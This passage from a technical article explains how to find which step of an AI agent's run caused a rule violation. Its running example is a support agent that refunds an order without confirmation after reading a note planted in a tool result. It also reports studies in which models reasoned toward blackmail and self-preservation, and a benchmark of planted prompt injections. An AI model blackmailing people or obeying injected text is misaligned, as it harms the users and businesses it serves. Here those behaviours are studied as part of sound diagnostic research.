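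The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The gap was smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail runs, 62% to 65% of the handwritten and borrowed sentences shifted the model's plan there, compared with 67% of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues' examples suggest that the model often ignored a sentence that didn't fit, or soon overwrote it.

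This doesn't quite show that authorship is what matters. Macar and colleagues matched the sentences only roughly by meaning, so the resampled ones may also have been more specific to the situation. They also edited sentences of reasoning, where an odd style is more noticeable than in a forced tool call or a short question to a customer. Still, it's prudent to look for a replacement among the model's own outputs first. For the refund run, the investigator could draw a few hundred plans from $s_2$ and use one that asks the customer. If none does, the investigator has to write the correction. If that correction doesn't prevent the violation, the result is weak evidence that step 2 didn't matter, because the agent may have ignored text it didn't write.

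Swapping the model has the same difficulty. A new model that takes over at step 3 reads a plan another model wrote. If it stops to ask the customer, that might be because it is better behaved, or because it gives less weight to a plan that doesn't sound like its own. Starting the new model from step 1 avoids the problem, but it may then never reach the situation under investigation.

Models can also restore what an edit removes. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to intervene before a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them completely hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and affected the rate more. If a redraw of step 2 deletes the plan to refund and the agent makes the same plan again at step 3, a single intervention will understate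 the plan's influence. The investigator should therefore record whether the removed content came back.

### Histories that do not match the world

Editing a transcript doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the agent would have lied to the customer at step 4 if it had not refunded the order. They delete the refund call from the history and let the agent continue, but the shop's database still contains the refund. If the agent looks up the order again, it finds a refund that is missing from its history. It may apologise for a colleague's mistake or report a fault in the system. No run of the real agent could have reached that state, so its behaviour there is weak evidence about the original violation.

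The remedy is to restore the environment to the point of the edit and regenerate everything after it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that lets agents return to earlier checkpoints. In one case, restoring a checkpoint brought back a condition that the next action depended on, which written feedback had failed to do. In another, the system misdiagnosed the error and stored the wrong diagnosis in the agent's memory, where it kept causing harm after the environment was back in a suitable state. A test of a specification violation is vulnerable to the same problem if the agent keeps notes between steps.

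An investigator who edits a tool result also needs to edit the environment to match. If the investigator removes the note from the result at step 1 but leaves it in the order record, the agent will find it if it looks up the order again. Later text may also repeat what the investigator removed. Deleting the note before step 3 achieves little if the plan from step 2 still includes the claim that refunds have prior approval. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) saw a related effect in a web agent that had to pick actions from a list. When they scrambled the model's internal representation of the list, the model could still recover its choice if it had used the same item at an earlier step.

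*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more careful way to edit a history. Its method removes faulty memory records from everything the agent can retrieve. It then recomputes the selected steps in their original order, and withholds claims that depended on the faulty records until it has generated replacements. This preserves more of the original run than regenerating everything after the edit, but it requires a correct list of what each later step depended on. Regenerating everything is safer for attribution because it needs no such list.

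### How quickly branches diverge

Even a consistent branch soon stops resembling the original run. Aghzal and colleagues measured this with a small Qwen model on live websites. They removed the agent's original first action from the list of available actions and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in 28.1% of pairs, followed by 22.2% and 27.3% at the next two steps. After one step, the pages the two runs had reached shared only about half of their words.

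Some of this divergence may come from ordinary randomness or changes to the websites. Aghzal and colleagues don't report how often two unaltered runs agreed, so we can't tell how much. The change also made the original first action impossible, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how much divergence a subtler edit would cause.

Divergence does not invalidate $\hat{D}_k$, which compares violation rates over whole runs, but an investigator can't compare the runs step by step after they diverge. If a changed run complies, a difference between its seventh step and the original's doesn't show that the seventh step mattered, because by then the agent may be on another page doing something else. To find out whether a later step mattered, the investigator has to save a state at that step and branch again.

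The altered run may also break the same clause in a different way. An agent that asks the customer about the late parcel might then refund a different order without asking. $Y_c$ is then 1 in both arms, so the measured effect of the correction is zero, even though the correction prevented the refund under investigation. Recording the breach step and the order number for each continuation would show that the breaches were different.

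### Controls for a convincing re-run

Each control deals with a different way in which a re-run can mislead.

| Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Original output replayed at the same step | The agent would have complied on a second attempt anyway |
| Replay certificate for the restored state | Restoring the run changed the agent's behaviour |
| Rewording that keeps the meaning | Any edit at that point would have disturbed the agent |
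| Similar correction at another step | The correction works wherever it appears |
| Check that the agent took up the change | The agent ignored the correction, so the step seems not to matter |
| New runs of the successful correction | One of many attempted corrections succeeded by luck |

The rewording control matters most for edits to the history. In the refund run, the investigator would replace "refund the order" in the plan with "issue a refund for this order". If this lowers the violation rate about as much as deleting the plan does, the drop from deleting the plan is not evidence that its content caused the violation.

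Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every failed run instead of letting it choose the step, and the average effect of its corrections fell from 45 percentage points to 28. Corrections at the last step still rescued many runs, so a successful correction doesn't single out one step unless corrections at other steps do worse.

An investigator who tries several corrections and keeps the best one needs to test it again on new runs. Suppose they test ten corrections with five runs each, and one prevents the violation in all five. Those five runs are a biased sample, because the investigator chose the correction for doing well in them. Comparing new runs that use only that correction with new runs that use none gives a fair estimate of its effect.

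A re-run can pass all of these checks and still not identify a mistake. Asking the customer at step 1 instead of looking up the order would probably have prevented the violation too, but the look-up was correct. The experiment tests whether a change prevents the violation. The investigator has to judge separately whether the replaced output was wrong, based on the clause and what the agent knew at the time.

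## Estimating each step's effect on the violation

Replacing an output with a better one tests a correction that someone has already thought of. An investigator can also resample the agent's output at each step, without proposing a correction, and count how often the violation recurs. The counts show how the risk built up over the run and how much each step added.

### The violation probability

The *violation probability* $V_k$ is the share of continuations that break the clause when the investigator keeps every step before step $k$ and lets the agent draw step $k$ and everything after it again. With $m$ branches from the saved state $x_k$, the estimate is

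$$\hat{V}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Y_c\big(\tau_j^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\tau_j^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th branch together with the steps it kept. For a run of $n$ steps that broke the clause, $V_{n+1} = 1$, because keeping every step keeps the violation.

Suppose an investigator starts 50 branches from each step of the refund run and gets these results, which are invented for illustration.

| Step $k$ | Branches that broke the clause | $\hat{V}_k$ | Effect against the original run, $1-\hat{V}_k$ | Rise, $\hat{V}_{k+1}-\hat{V}_k$ |
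|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, look-up | 15 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 2, plan | 16 of 50 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 3, refund call | 47 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4, message | 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

When branches start from the beginning, the agent refunds without confirmation in 30% of them. Keeping the original look-up hardly changes that, because the agent looks up the order and reads the same note in nearly every branch. Keeping the plan as well raises the figure to 94%. In the other three branches, the agent stops at step 3 and asks the customer. By step 4 the refund has been issued, so every branch breaks the clause. For a forbidden action, $V_k$ is 1 at every step after the breach, so the investigator did not need to run those last 50 branches.

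### Why the look-up seems to matter

Shah measures a step's effect by comparing its branches with the original run, as in the fourth column. By that measure, the look-up at step 1 is the most influential step, although it was the right thing to do. This is because a branch from step 1 also draws a new plan at step 2, and the new plan prevents the violation.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that redrawing a step along with every later step can completely hide the decisive step. The proof uses an artificial chain of four steps, each 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 3 have no connection to the outcome. Step 2 retrieves a value, step 4 copies it nine times in ten, and the outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In a run where both are 1, redrawing from either step 1 or step 2 lowers the expected outcome by 0.50, even though step 1 is irrelevant. Steps 3 and 4 also tie,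 at 0.05. These ties occur on every run of the chain, so sampling more branches would not break them.

One remedy is to choose the latest step whose interval excludes zero, as Shah does to find the commitment step. This rule skips early steps that look important only because of what comes after them.

The other remedy is to measure the *rise* from one step to the next, $V_{k+1} - V_k$. Both sets of branches redraw everything after step $k$, and they differ only in whether they keep step $k$ itself. This is the comparison with an unchanged arm from the previous section, with a plain redraw as the change. Macar and colleagues use the same difference to measure how single sentences of reasoning moved a model's decision about whether to interview a job applicant. The rises add up neatly:

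$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(V_{k+1}-V_k) = V_{n+1}-V_1 = 1-V_1.$$

In the refund run the rises are 0.02, 0.62, 0.06 and 0, which sum to 0.70. The plan accounts for 89% of the total and the look-up for 3%. On Mahale's chain the rises are 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, so they separate the irrelevant steps from the ones that matter. A rise is negative if the step made the violation less likely.

The remaining 0.30 isn't attributed to any step, because it is the probability, before the agent has done anything, that it will break the clause in this situation. If that probability were 1, every rise would be zero and the method could not locate a step. This limits how often the method applies. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks and analyzed failures only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes.

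The risk may also build up without any large rise. *Executable Prefix Values* uses the probability of success, so a fall in that probability corresponds to a rise in $V_k$. It calls a failure a cliff if the largest fall makes up at least half of all the falls combined, and erosion otherwise. Of its 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The refund run is clearly a cliff. For a run that eroded, the investigator should report the whole series of $V_k$, because naming any single step would be misleading.

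The largest rise and the commitment rule can point to different steps even with perfect estimates. On Mahale's chain, the largest rise is at the retrieval, but Shah's rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs Mahale applied it to. The rule finds the last chance to avoid the outcome. The largest rise is where the outcome became much more likely, which is closer to what people mean when they ask where a run went wrong.

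### Holding later chance fixed

Mahale prefers a third method, *common random numbers*. Each branch reuses the original run's random draws for the later steps, so a later step changes only if its inputs have changed. On the artificial chain, redrawing an irrelevant step therefore has exactly zero effect.

Mahale also proves that the converse fails, so an effect of zero in one run doesn't show that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, step 4 inverts the value from step 2 instead of copying it. The two contributions to the outcome then cancel, and step 2 gets an effect of zero even though it changes the outcome by 0.25 when the later steps stay fixed. This cancellation may be rare in practice because it requires the two contributions to have equal weight.

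Sharing random draws is also difficult with a language model, because branches soon contain different text. If 18% of the probability at some position has shifted to other tokens, even the best method makes two branches choose the same token there only 82% of the time. The simplest method did far worse in Mahale's simulations with large vocabularies. The rises avoid this difficulty because they compare averages over fresh draws.

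When the agent always writes the same thing at a step, redrawing that step returns the original output, so all redrawing methods measure an effect of zero however important the output was. Mahale recommends reading each effect next to the *change rate*, the share of redraws that differ from the original. If the refund call came out identical in all 50 branches at step 3, we couldn't tell from the zero effect whether the call contributed to the violation.

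### How the choice of interval moves the verdict

The commitment rule uses a confidence interval, and in the refund run the step it selects depends on the type of interval. At step 3, 47 of 50 branches broke the clause. A *Wilson interval*, which is designed to work well for proportions near 0 or 1, runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. It excludes 1, so redrawing step 3 has an effect and the rule selects the refund call.

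A *percentile bootstrap* gives a different answer. It draws 50 outcomes with replacement from the 50 observed ones, calculates the effect $1-\hat{V}_3$, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. A bootstrap sample contains none of the three compliant branches with probability

$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.045.$$

The effect is zero in those samples, which make up more than 2.5% of the total, so the interval's lower end is zero. Step 3 therefore no longer qualifies, and the rule selects the plan at step 2. With four compliant branches, the probability of such a sample would have been about 0.015, and the rule would have selected step 3 with either interval. Shah reports a Wilson interval for the proportion and a bootstrap interval for the difference, but doesn't specify the type of bootstrap.

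Strictly, the Wilson interval gives the right answer here. If the agent can never avoid the violation from step 3, no branch from that step can comply, so one genuinely compliant branch shows that the violation was still avoidable. But a Wilson interval excludes 1 whenever at least one branch complies, so the selected step can move later just because the investigator ran more branches. If the true $V_3$ were 0.99, 50 branches would include a compliant one 39% of the time, and 500 branches almost always would.

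Scoring errors make this worse. If a judge mistakes a violation for compliance in 2% of cases, it has a 64% chance of making at least one such mistake across 50 branches that all broke the clause. The rule takes the latest step that passes, so it is likely to select one where the agent could no longer comply.

The investigator should therefore state a minimum effect before looking at the results. With a minimum of 0.10, a step counts only if the whole interval for $1-V_k$ lies above 0.10. The Wilson interval is 0.54 to 0.79 at step 2 and 0.02 to 0.16 at step 3, so the investigator would attribute the violation to step 2. Step 3 would have needed ten compliant branches to count. The right minimum depends on the purpose. A developer collecting compliant examples for training might accept an effect of 0.06, or about 17 redraws per example, but someone writing an incident report probably wouldn't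 say that the agent still had a real choice at a step with that effect.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* fixes its thresholds in advance. It places the *point of no return* at the first step after which the upper end of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval for the chance of success stays below 0.15. If the same rule were applied to compliance, the refund run would pass the point of no return as soon as the agent had written its plan, because the upper end is 0.14. Any threshold leaves borderline cases, and this is one, since four compliant branches instead of three would have raised the upper end to 0.17, above the threshold.

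### Whether a second measurement would agree

Small rises are hard to distinguish from noise. The look-up's rise of 0.02 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.20, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The plan's rise of 0.62 has an interval of about 0.47 to 0.77, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested how repeatable such measurements are. A small Qwen model played ALFWorld, a household text game, and Zhang chose four turns from each of 43 runs. At each turn, Zhang compared the success rate after the original action with the average success rate after four alternatives. Zhang ran 16 continuations for each action, then repeated the experiment with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

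The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. The ordinary correlation depends mostly on the few large effects, which appeared in both sets. The rank correlation also depends on the order of the many small effects, which was mostly noise. Only 3 of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero. The rank correlation within a single run was higher, with a median of 0.60, although Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs.

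An investigator can therefore have some confidence in a large effect estimated from 16 continuations, but not in a ranking of all the steps. Zhang's experiment measured task success in one game with one model. Effects on violations might be easier or harder to measure, depending on how often the agent breaks the clause from each state.

### Joint and redundant causes

Many attribution methods test one step at a time. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the comparison as

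$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \to \varnothing]),$$

which is the change in a run's score $U$ when the investigator removes event $e_i$ and executes the rest again. This works badly when the effect of one event depends on another.

Suppose the agent issues the refund only because it misread the shop's rule at one step and took the complaint as permission at another. The two steps are *joint causes*, so correcting either mistake prevents the violation. Each step then looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to 2 for a single violation.

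*Redundant causes* lead to the opposite error. Suppose the agent copies the false approval into its plan and into a notes file that it reads before every payment, and either copy is enough to make it refund. If the investigator corrects only one copy, the agent follows the other, so each correction has zero effect. The run has a breach step but no decisive step, because no single correction would have prevented the violation.

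Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of *actual causation* handles redundancy by letting the investigator change something else first. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some *contingency*, a setting of the other parts of the run that doesn't prevent the outcome by itself. The agent still issues the refund when the investigator corrects only the notes, but not when the investigator also corrects the plan, so the plan is a cause. Reversing the roles shows that the notes are a cause too. Versions of the definition differ on whether each redundant event is a cause or only part of one.

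The account also distinguishes a cause from an unused backup. Suppose the agent's plan mentioned a refund, so the agent never opened the notes, but it would have opened them otherwise. Correcting the plan alone doesn't prevent the refund, because the agent then turns to the notes. But if the investigator keeps the notes closed, correcting the plan prevents the refund and correcting the notes makes no difference, so only the plan is a cause. An engineer still needs to fix both, since the notes would have caused the next violation.

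This gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the same settings always lead to the same result. With a language model, the investigator has to test each contingency on many branches and compare violation rates. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A forty-step run has 780 pairs of steps, so the investigator would test only pairs they have some reason to suspect from the transcript, such as two places where the same false claim appears.

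### Dividing credit with Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total among contributors whose effects depend on one another. For a set of steps $S$, let $v(S)$ be the violation rate when the investigator holds the steps in $S$ at their original outputs and redraws the others. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ steps, the share of step $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

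The investigator adds steps to the held set one at a time, records how much each addition raises the violation rate, and averages each step's effect over every possible order. The shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing) = 1 - V_1$, the same total as the rises. The rises come from using only the chronological order.

Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run that ends badly only if the first two steps both go wrong. The exact total in the test is 0.91, which corresponds to each step going wrong 30% of the time. The exact values under the other measures can be calculated from that rate.

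| Step | Effect against the original run | Rise | Exact Shapley value | Shah's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.455 | 0.45 |
| Third (irrelevant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Sum | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.909 |

The two steps have identical roles, but the rise at the second is more than three times as large. After the first step went wrong, the second was the only remaining chance to avoid the violation, so keeping it raised the probability of a violation more. Shapley values ignore the order and divide the credit equally. For a redundant pair with the same 30% rate, the entire rise of 0.49 would occur at the first step, and Shapley values would again divide it equally. Shah's tests don't include a redundant pair.

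Shah's validation is also entirely synthetic. In a second test, Shah planted the decision that mattered in the middle step of three, and the estimator found that step. Shah is right to insist on such tests because they can catch mistakes in the estimators. But they don't show that the estimators find the right step in a real agent's run, where one early output can change what the later steps are about.

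Shapley values create another problem for real agents, because some of the orders keep a late step fixed while redrawing an earlier one. In the refund run, the investigator would have to force the original refund call at step 3 after the agent had planned to ask the customer. That combination might never occur naturally, but the agent's reaction to it would count toward the average. The rises avoid this problem because they always keep an unbroken beginning of the real run. They seem the safer default for a sequence of decisions by one agent, with Shapley values reserved for suspected joint or redundant causes.

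Other papers use the same tool to divide different quantities. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* separates the effect of an agent's action into a part that occurs through later agents' actions and a part that occurs through the environment. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit for an outcome between an agent's policy and luck in its environment.

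### What a full set of branches costs

A branch from step $k$ of an $n$-step run has to generate $n-k+1$ steps, assuming it ends at about the same length. With $m$ branches from every step, the total is

$$m\sum_{k=1}^{n}(n-k+1) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For a run of 40 steps with 50 branches per step, this comes to 41,000 generated steps, the equivalent of 1,025 complete runs. If the investigator has no snapshots and re-executes the recorded actions for every branch, that adds 39,000 tool steps but no model calls.

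Computing exact Shapley values for a 40-step run is impractical, because 40 steps form about a trillion sets. Shah instead samples random orders of the steps. Each order requires 40 new violation rates, or 2,000 branches at 50 branches per rate. Shah measures these rates again for every order because reusing old values would make the results look more certain than they are. Dividing the run into three or four blocks and treating each block as a single contributor makes the calculation manageable.

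When the violation is a forbidden action, the investigator can reduce the work by skipping every step after the breach and stopping a branch as soon as it breaks the clause. Step limits need more care. In *Executable Prefix Values*, 31% of continuations ran out of steps and counted as failures. If the forbidden action is a refund, an agent that runs out of steps before issuing it would count as compliant. This could make a step look like a chance to avoid the violation when the agent had only been slow.

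If the same kind of violation occurs in many runs, the investigator can spread the branches across them. In the study of job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 lines of reasoning for each version of a résumé and continued each one once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged within each group. This method finds the kinds of output that tend to shift the decision in one direction, but it can't explain an individual run.

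### Searching for the change point

If the risk jumps once and stays high, the investigator doesn't need to sample every step. A binary search on $V_k$ takes about six estimates for a forty-step trajectory. At 50 branches per estimate, that is 300 branches instead of 2,000.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a version of this method for single tokens in a model's answer. The search compares the probability of a correct answer at the two ends of a segment. If the difference is below a preset threshold, it drops the segment. Otherwise, it splits the segment in two and repeats. The report notes that this is guaranteed to find every important token only if the probability almost always moves in the same direction. That condition fails in the report's own example, an answer to a mathematics problem in which one lucky token made success likely and a later one put it at risk again.

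Agents can recover in the same way. Suppose the refund agent drafts an unconfirmed refund at step 8, reconsiders at step 18 and then commits to the refund at step 30, so that $V_k$ goes from 0.3 to 0.9, back to 0.3 and up to 0.9 again. An investigator who samples step 12 finds a high risk, searches the earlier steps and blames step 8, from which the agent had recovered. An investigator who compares steps 5 and 25 finds no difference and misses both the first mistake and the recovery. In a real example from *Executable Prefix Values*, the chance of fixing a software bug was 25% at the start of a run and 62% after forty steps, and two separate samples gave the same figures. Only 2 of the paper's 47 curves showed a recovery clearly larger than the noise, so the problem may be uncommon, at least in coding tasks.

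A coarse scan before the search reduces the danger. *Executable Prefix Values* first runs eight continuations from every fifth step, or every tenth step after step 50. It searches between neighbouring points that differ by at least 0.25, then raises the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest fall. This took 331 continuations per run, including 55 that only tested the judges' answers.

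The result is still imprecise. In simulated repeats based on the measured curves, the procedure found the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time, and came within three steps 47% of the time. Many of the runs were erosion, where several small falls are close in size and the largest is hard to pick out. Starting the search at the step named by a judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, barely helped, because that step had a large enough fall in only 40 of 940 simulated searches. A judge's list of candidates may work better for violations that happen at one clear decision, though nobody seems to have tested this.

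*Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling* (Merck, 2025) uses a statistical model to choose where to sample the next continuation. The model assumes that the chance of a correct answer drops once, from a moderate level to a low one. After each continuation, the method updates the probability that the drop is at each sentence, then samples where the next result should be most informative. This took about 100 continuations for a whole solution, whereas the original dataset used 100 for every sentence.

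Merck tried the search on only ten wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and the saving depends on there being one clear error. In one solution, the model wavered between two readings of the question and there was no clear drop. Merck suggests adding the possibility that no such point exists. Someone investigating a violation needs that option too, because a search that must return a step will return one even when the risk rose gradually or was high from the start.

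## Separating the model's fault from the environment's and the user's

In the refund run, most of the rise in risk comes at step 2, where the agent planned the refund. The shop can't tell from this whether to complain to the model's developer or clean up its own order records, because the agent wrote its plan after reading a note somebody had added saying that refunds had prior approval.

Re-running the agent without the note would show whether the note helped *cause* the unconfirmed refund. It wouldn't show who was at *fault*, meaning who should have prevented the refund, because that depends on the duties the specification gives to the model, the business that deployed it and the user. The model is at fault when it had enough information to follow the clause, was able to follow it and didn't. Fault here means that the model's developer has something to fix, not that the model is morally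 to blame.

### What the note caused

Suppose the investigator starts 50 branches from step 2 under each of three conditions. All three counts are invented, and the first comes from the earlier illustration.

| Condition | Branches that broke the clause |
|---|---|
| Original record, original model | 16 of 50 |
| Note removed, original model | 1 of 50 |
| Original record, another model | 2 of 50 |

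To remove the note, the investigator deletes it from both the order record and the agent's context.

Removing the note lowers the violation rate from 0.32 to 0.02, a difference of 0.30 (95% interval about 0.16 to 0.44), so the note was a cause of the violation. Swapping the model lowers the rate by 0.28 (95% interval about 0.13 to 0.42), so the original model's way of handling the note was also a cause. Because these are joint causes, their effects add up to 0.58, nearly twice the original rate. An investigator therefore can't convert the effects into shares of fault, for instance by saying that the note was 52% responsible.

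The swap also shows that compliance was possible despite the shop's records, because the other model read the same note and complied in 48 branches. The investigator should read some of those branches, since a model that never refunds anything would comply just as often. If every model tested had followed the note, the shop would have an urgent reason to fix its records, but the agent would still have a duty to ask for confirmation.

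### Whether the note had any authority

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* recognises three sources of instructions: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on its models) and users. It classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs", and says the model should treat any instructions in them "as information rather than as commands that must be heeded".

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, had a similar default for quoted text, attachments and tool outputs. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, instructions found there "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still gives each instruction a level of authority, but a run should be judged by the wording in force on the day it took place.

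The note reached the agent in a tool result, so under either rule it couldn't waive the shop's requirement by itself. An agent may still use what it reads. Anthropic accepts that its model might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool, and asks it to be more sceptical of unreliable websites. If the order record had contained a dispatch date, the agent could have relied on it. But the note contradicted a rule in the system prompt, and the agent could have resolved this by asking the customer one question, so on these facts the model was at fault.

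The verdict would change if the shop's system prompt had included the sentence "Managers record approvals in the notes field, and you may rely on them," because the note's authority would then come from the system prompt. A refund based on a manager's note would either comply with the shop's instructions or expose a conflict between two of them, and the conflict would be the shop's fault. If couriers and customers could also write in that field, the shop would be at fault for having the agent trust it. The investigator therefore needs to know who could edit the field, which the trajectory may not show.

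The same reasoning applies to agents that direct other agents. Under Anthropic's constitution, a model that sends instructions to subagents acts as their operator or user, and what the subagents send back is conversational input. If the directing agent orders an unconfirmed refund, the investigator should examine both agents' decisions. If a subagent reports that a refund was approved, the directing agent can't treat that report as the approval itself.

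An investigator can test whether a model pays attention to where an instruction comes from by keeping the words the same and attributing them to a different source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a *provenance swap*. They cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which found that models explicitly corrected identical wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared in the user, tool or memory roles than in the model's own reasoning. The likely explanation is that models challenge an error more readily when it doesn't appear to be their own. This would make the refund agent less likely to question the false approval at step 3, after copying it into its plan.

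For the refund run, the investigator could test the note in the system prompt, in the tool result, and in a customer's message. A model that follows the ranking of instructions should skip the confirmation far more often when the note is in the system prompt. Similar rates in all three places would point to a defect in the model, which cleaning up one shop's records wouldn't fix.

### When the user is at fault

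A user can cause a violation without being at fault for it. Suppose the shop forbids discounts above 10%, and a customer argues until the agent gives 30%. The customer's persistence helped cause the violation, but the model should have kept to the limit because users can't override a developer's rule. Harmful requests work the same way. OpenAI (2025) warns in the October 2025 Model Spec that the assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions, and exempts certain categories of request from the general duty to obey. A user who makes such a request is responsible for making it, but the model is still at fault for complying.

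The user is at fault when the agent reasonably relied on the user's false claim. For example, someone might pass a shop's identity check with stolen details and confirm a refund on another customer's order. The real customer never confirmed the refund, but the agent had no sign of that. The shop may share the fault if its identity check was too weak.

In tests, the user is often a language model as well. τ²-bench, the source of the airline run that AgentPex scored, uses one to play the customer. A simulated customer can depart from its script, for example by giving the wrong booking number or agreeing to a cancellation it was supposed to refuse. An agent that acts on this may end up with the wrong database state and a failing score even though it followed every clause, in which case the test is at fault. An overly agreeable simulated customer may also hide an agent's mistake by volunteering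 a confirmation that the agent would have failed to ask for. Investigators should compare the simulated user's messages with its script before they look for the agent's mistake.

### Separating bad luck from bad decisions

The rise in violation probability at a step reflects both what the model wrote and what came back from the environment. Write $V(s_k)$ for $V_k$, and let $Q(s_k,a_k)$ be the violation probability when the investigator keeps the output $a_k$ but lets the environment respond afresh. The rise then splits into two parts:

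$$V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)=\underbrace{Q(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)}_{\text{action's part}}+\underbrace{V(s_{k+1})-Q(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{environment's part}}.$$

The action's part compares this output with the model's average output from the same state. The environment's part compares the returned result with the average result for the same output.

To estimate $Q$, the investigator many times restores the saved state, forces the original output, executes the tool call again and lets the run continue. For this measurement, the tools' random streams should start from new positions, because restoring the original positions would reproduce the original result every time, so the environment's part would always be zero.

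Suppose the shop keeps two copies of its order records, one of which contains the note, and the look-up tool reads either copy with equal probability. The violation rate is 0.32 when the agent sees the note and 0.02 when it doesn't, so $Q$ is 0.17. If the agent saw the note in the run under investigation, the environment's part is $0.32-0.17=0.15$.

More generally, if the tool returns the note with probability $q$, the environment's part in a run that received it is

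$$0.32-\big[0.32q+0.02(1-q)\big]=0.30(1-q).$$

The split therefore counts nearly all of a rare note's effect of 0.30, but none of the effect of a note that is always present, because the average used for comparison already includes it. In the refund run, the note is always present, so the environment's part is zero at the look-up, and it stays zero afterwards if the refund tool always works. The split then assigns the entire rise to the model's actions, although deleting the note would prevent nearly all of the violations. The note's effect is included in $V_1$, the 0.30 that the split assigns to no step.

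This calculation is useful for causes that vary between attempts, such as a tool that sometimes times out or a simulated customer who goes off script. To measure the effect of a fixed defect, such as a misleading tool description or an impossible task, the investigator has to edit the environment and compare violation rates, as in the test with the note removed. A large contribution from the environment doesn't excuse the model. If a payment tool happens to time out and the agent pays twice, a clause against duplicate payments still required the agent to check whether the first payment went through.

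### Damage from earlier work

Sometimes an agent inherits a defective environment from its own earlier runs. ChainSWE (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the success rate per bug was 58.9% when the software was reset to a correct state and 36.5% when agents inherited it as their earlier runs had left it. ChainSWE attributes 48% of the later failures to the inherited state.

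These were failed repairs, but a violation can arise in the same way. The same support agent might have written the note in the order record last week, after misunderstanding a manager's email. In the refund run, the note would still look like part of the environment. Tracing it to its origin would reveal an earlier mistake by the same model, and correcting the records would help only until the agent wrote another such note. If a different company's agent had written it, that company would share the fault. The record of a tool result should therefore include who last changed the data, if the system keeps that information.

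*Context compaction* can remove information the agent needs later in the same run. To keep a long run within the model's limits, the surrounding software replaces older messages with a summary. If a customer refuses a refund at step 5 and the summary at step 20 omits the refusal, the agent may issue the refund at step 25 because it has no way to know about the refusal. The fault lies with whoever built the summariser, unless the agent writes its own summaries. In that case, the omission is a model output, and the investigator should consider step 20 as the decisive step.

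To isolate the effect of a summary, Min and colleagues continued the agent from each compaction point both with the new summary and with a less compacted history. The task and the recorded actions before that point were the same, so a difference in outcomes would come from the history the agent saw, provided the rebuilt AppWorld states really matched. They ran three to five continuations per condition, which can reveal an average effect over all the points but is too few to settle most individual cases. To explain one violation, an investigator would need many more continuations from the compaction that preceded it.

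### Counting violations by where they came from

An alternative to testing each run is to count which channels the harmful text came through across many violations, but this count can be misleading about which channels are dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this when they tried it on ActBench, a set of 24,000 agent runs in which planted text is meant to get agents to take unsafe actions.

The attack's channel could be labelled for 266 of the benchmark's 300 pairs of tasks. Of the 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% arrived in the response of an online service, and the rest came from local files and similar sources. Service responses delivered the attack in 225 of the 266 labelled pairs, or 84.6%, so the result would have been almost the same if both channels had been equally effective. The 84.9% figure is therefore not evidence that agents are especially trusting of online services.

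In a fairer comparison that adjusts for the type of behaviour and the method of attack, the odds of a successful attack were 1.15 times as high through service responses as through local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The true effect could therefore be a moderate reduction, no difference, or a doubling.

Comparing only the runs in which the agent had read the planted text would not have fixed this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify when the agent first read it in 96.65% of cases for service responses but only 69.31% for local sources. The missing cases might differ from the others, and the figure for local sources fell just below the 70% minimum they had set, so they declared the measurement a failure. A company that counts its own incidents could easily make the same mistake. If 85% of its violations begin with an order record, it should first check how much of everything its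 agents read is order records.

### When several features cause the same behaviour

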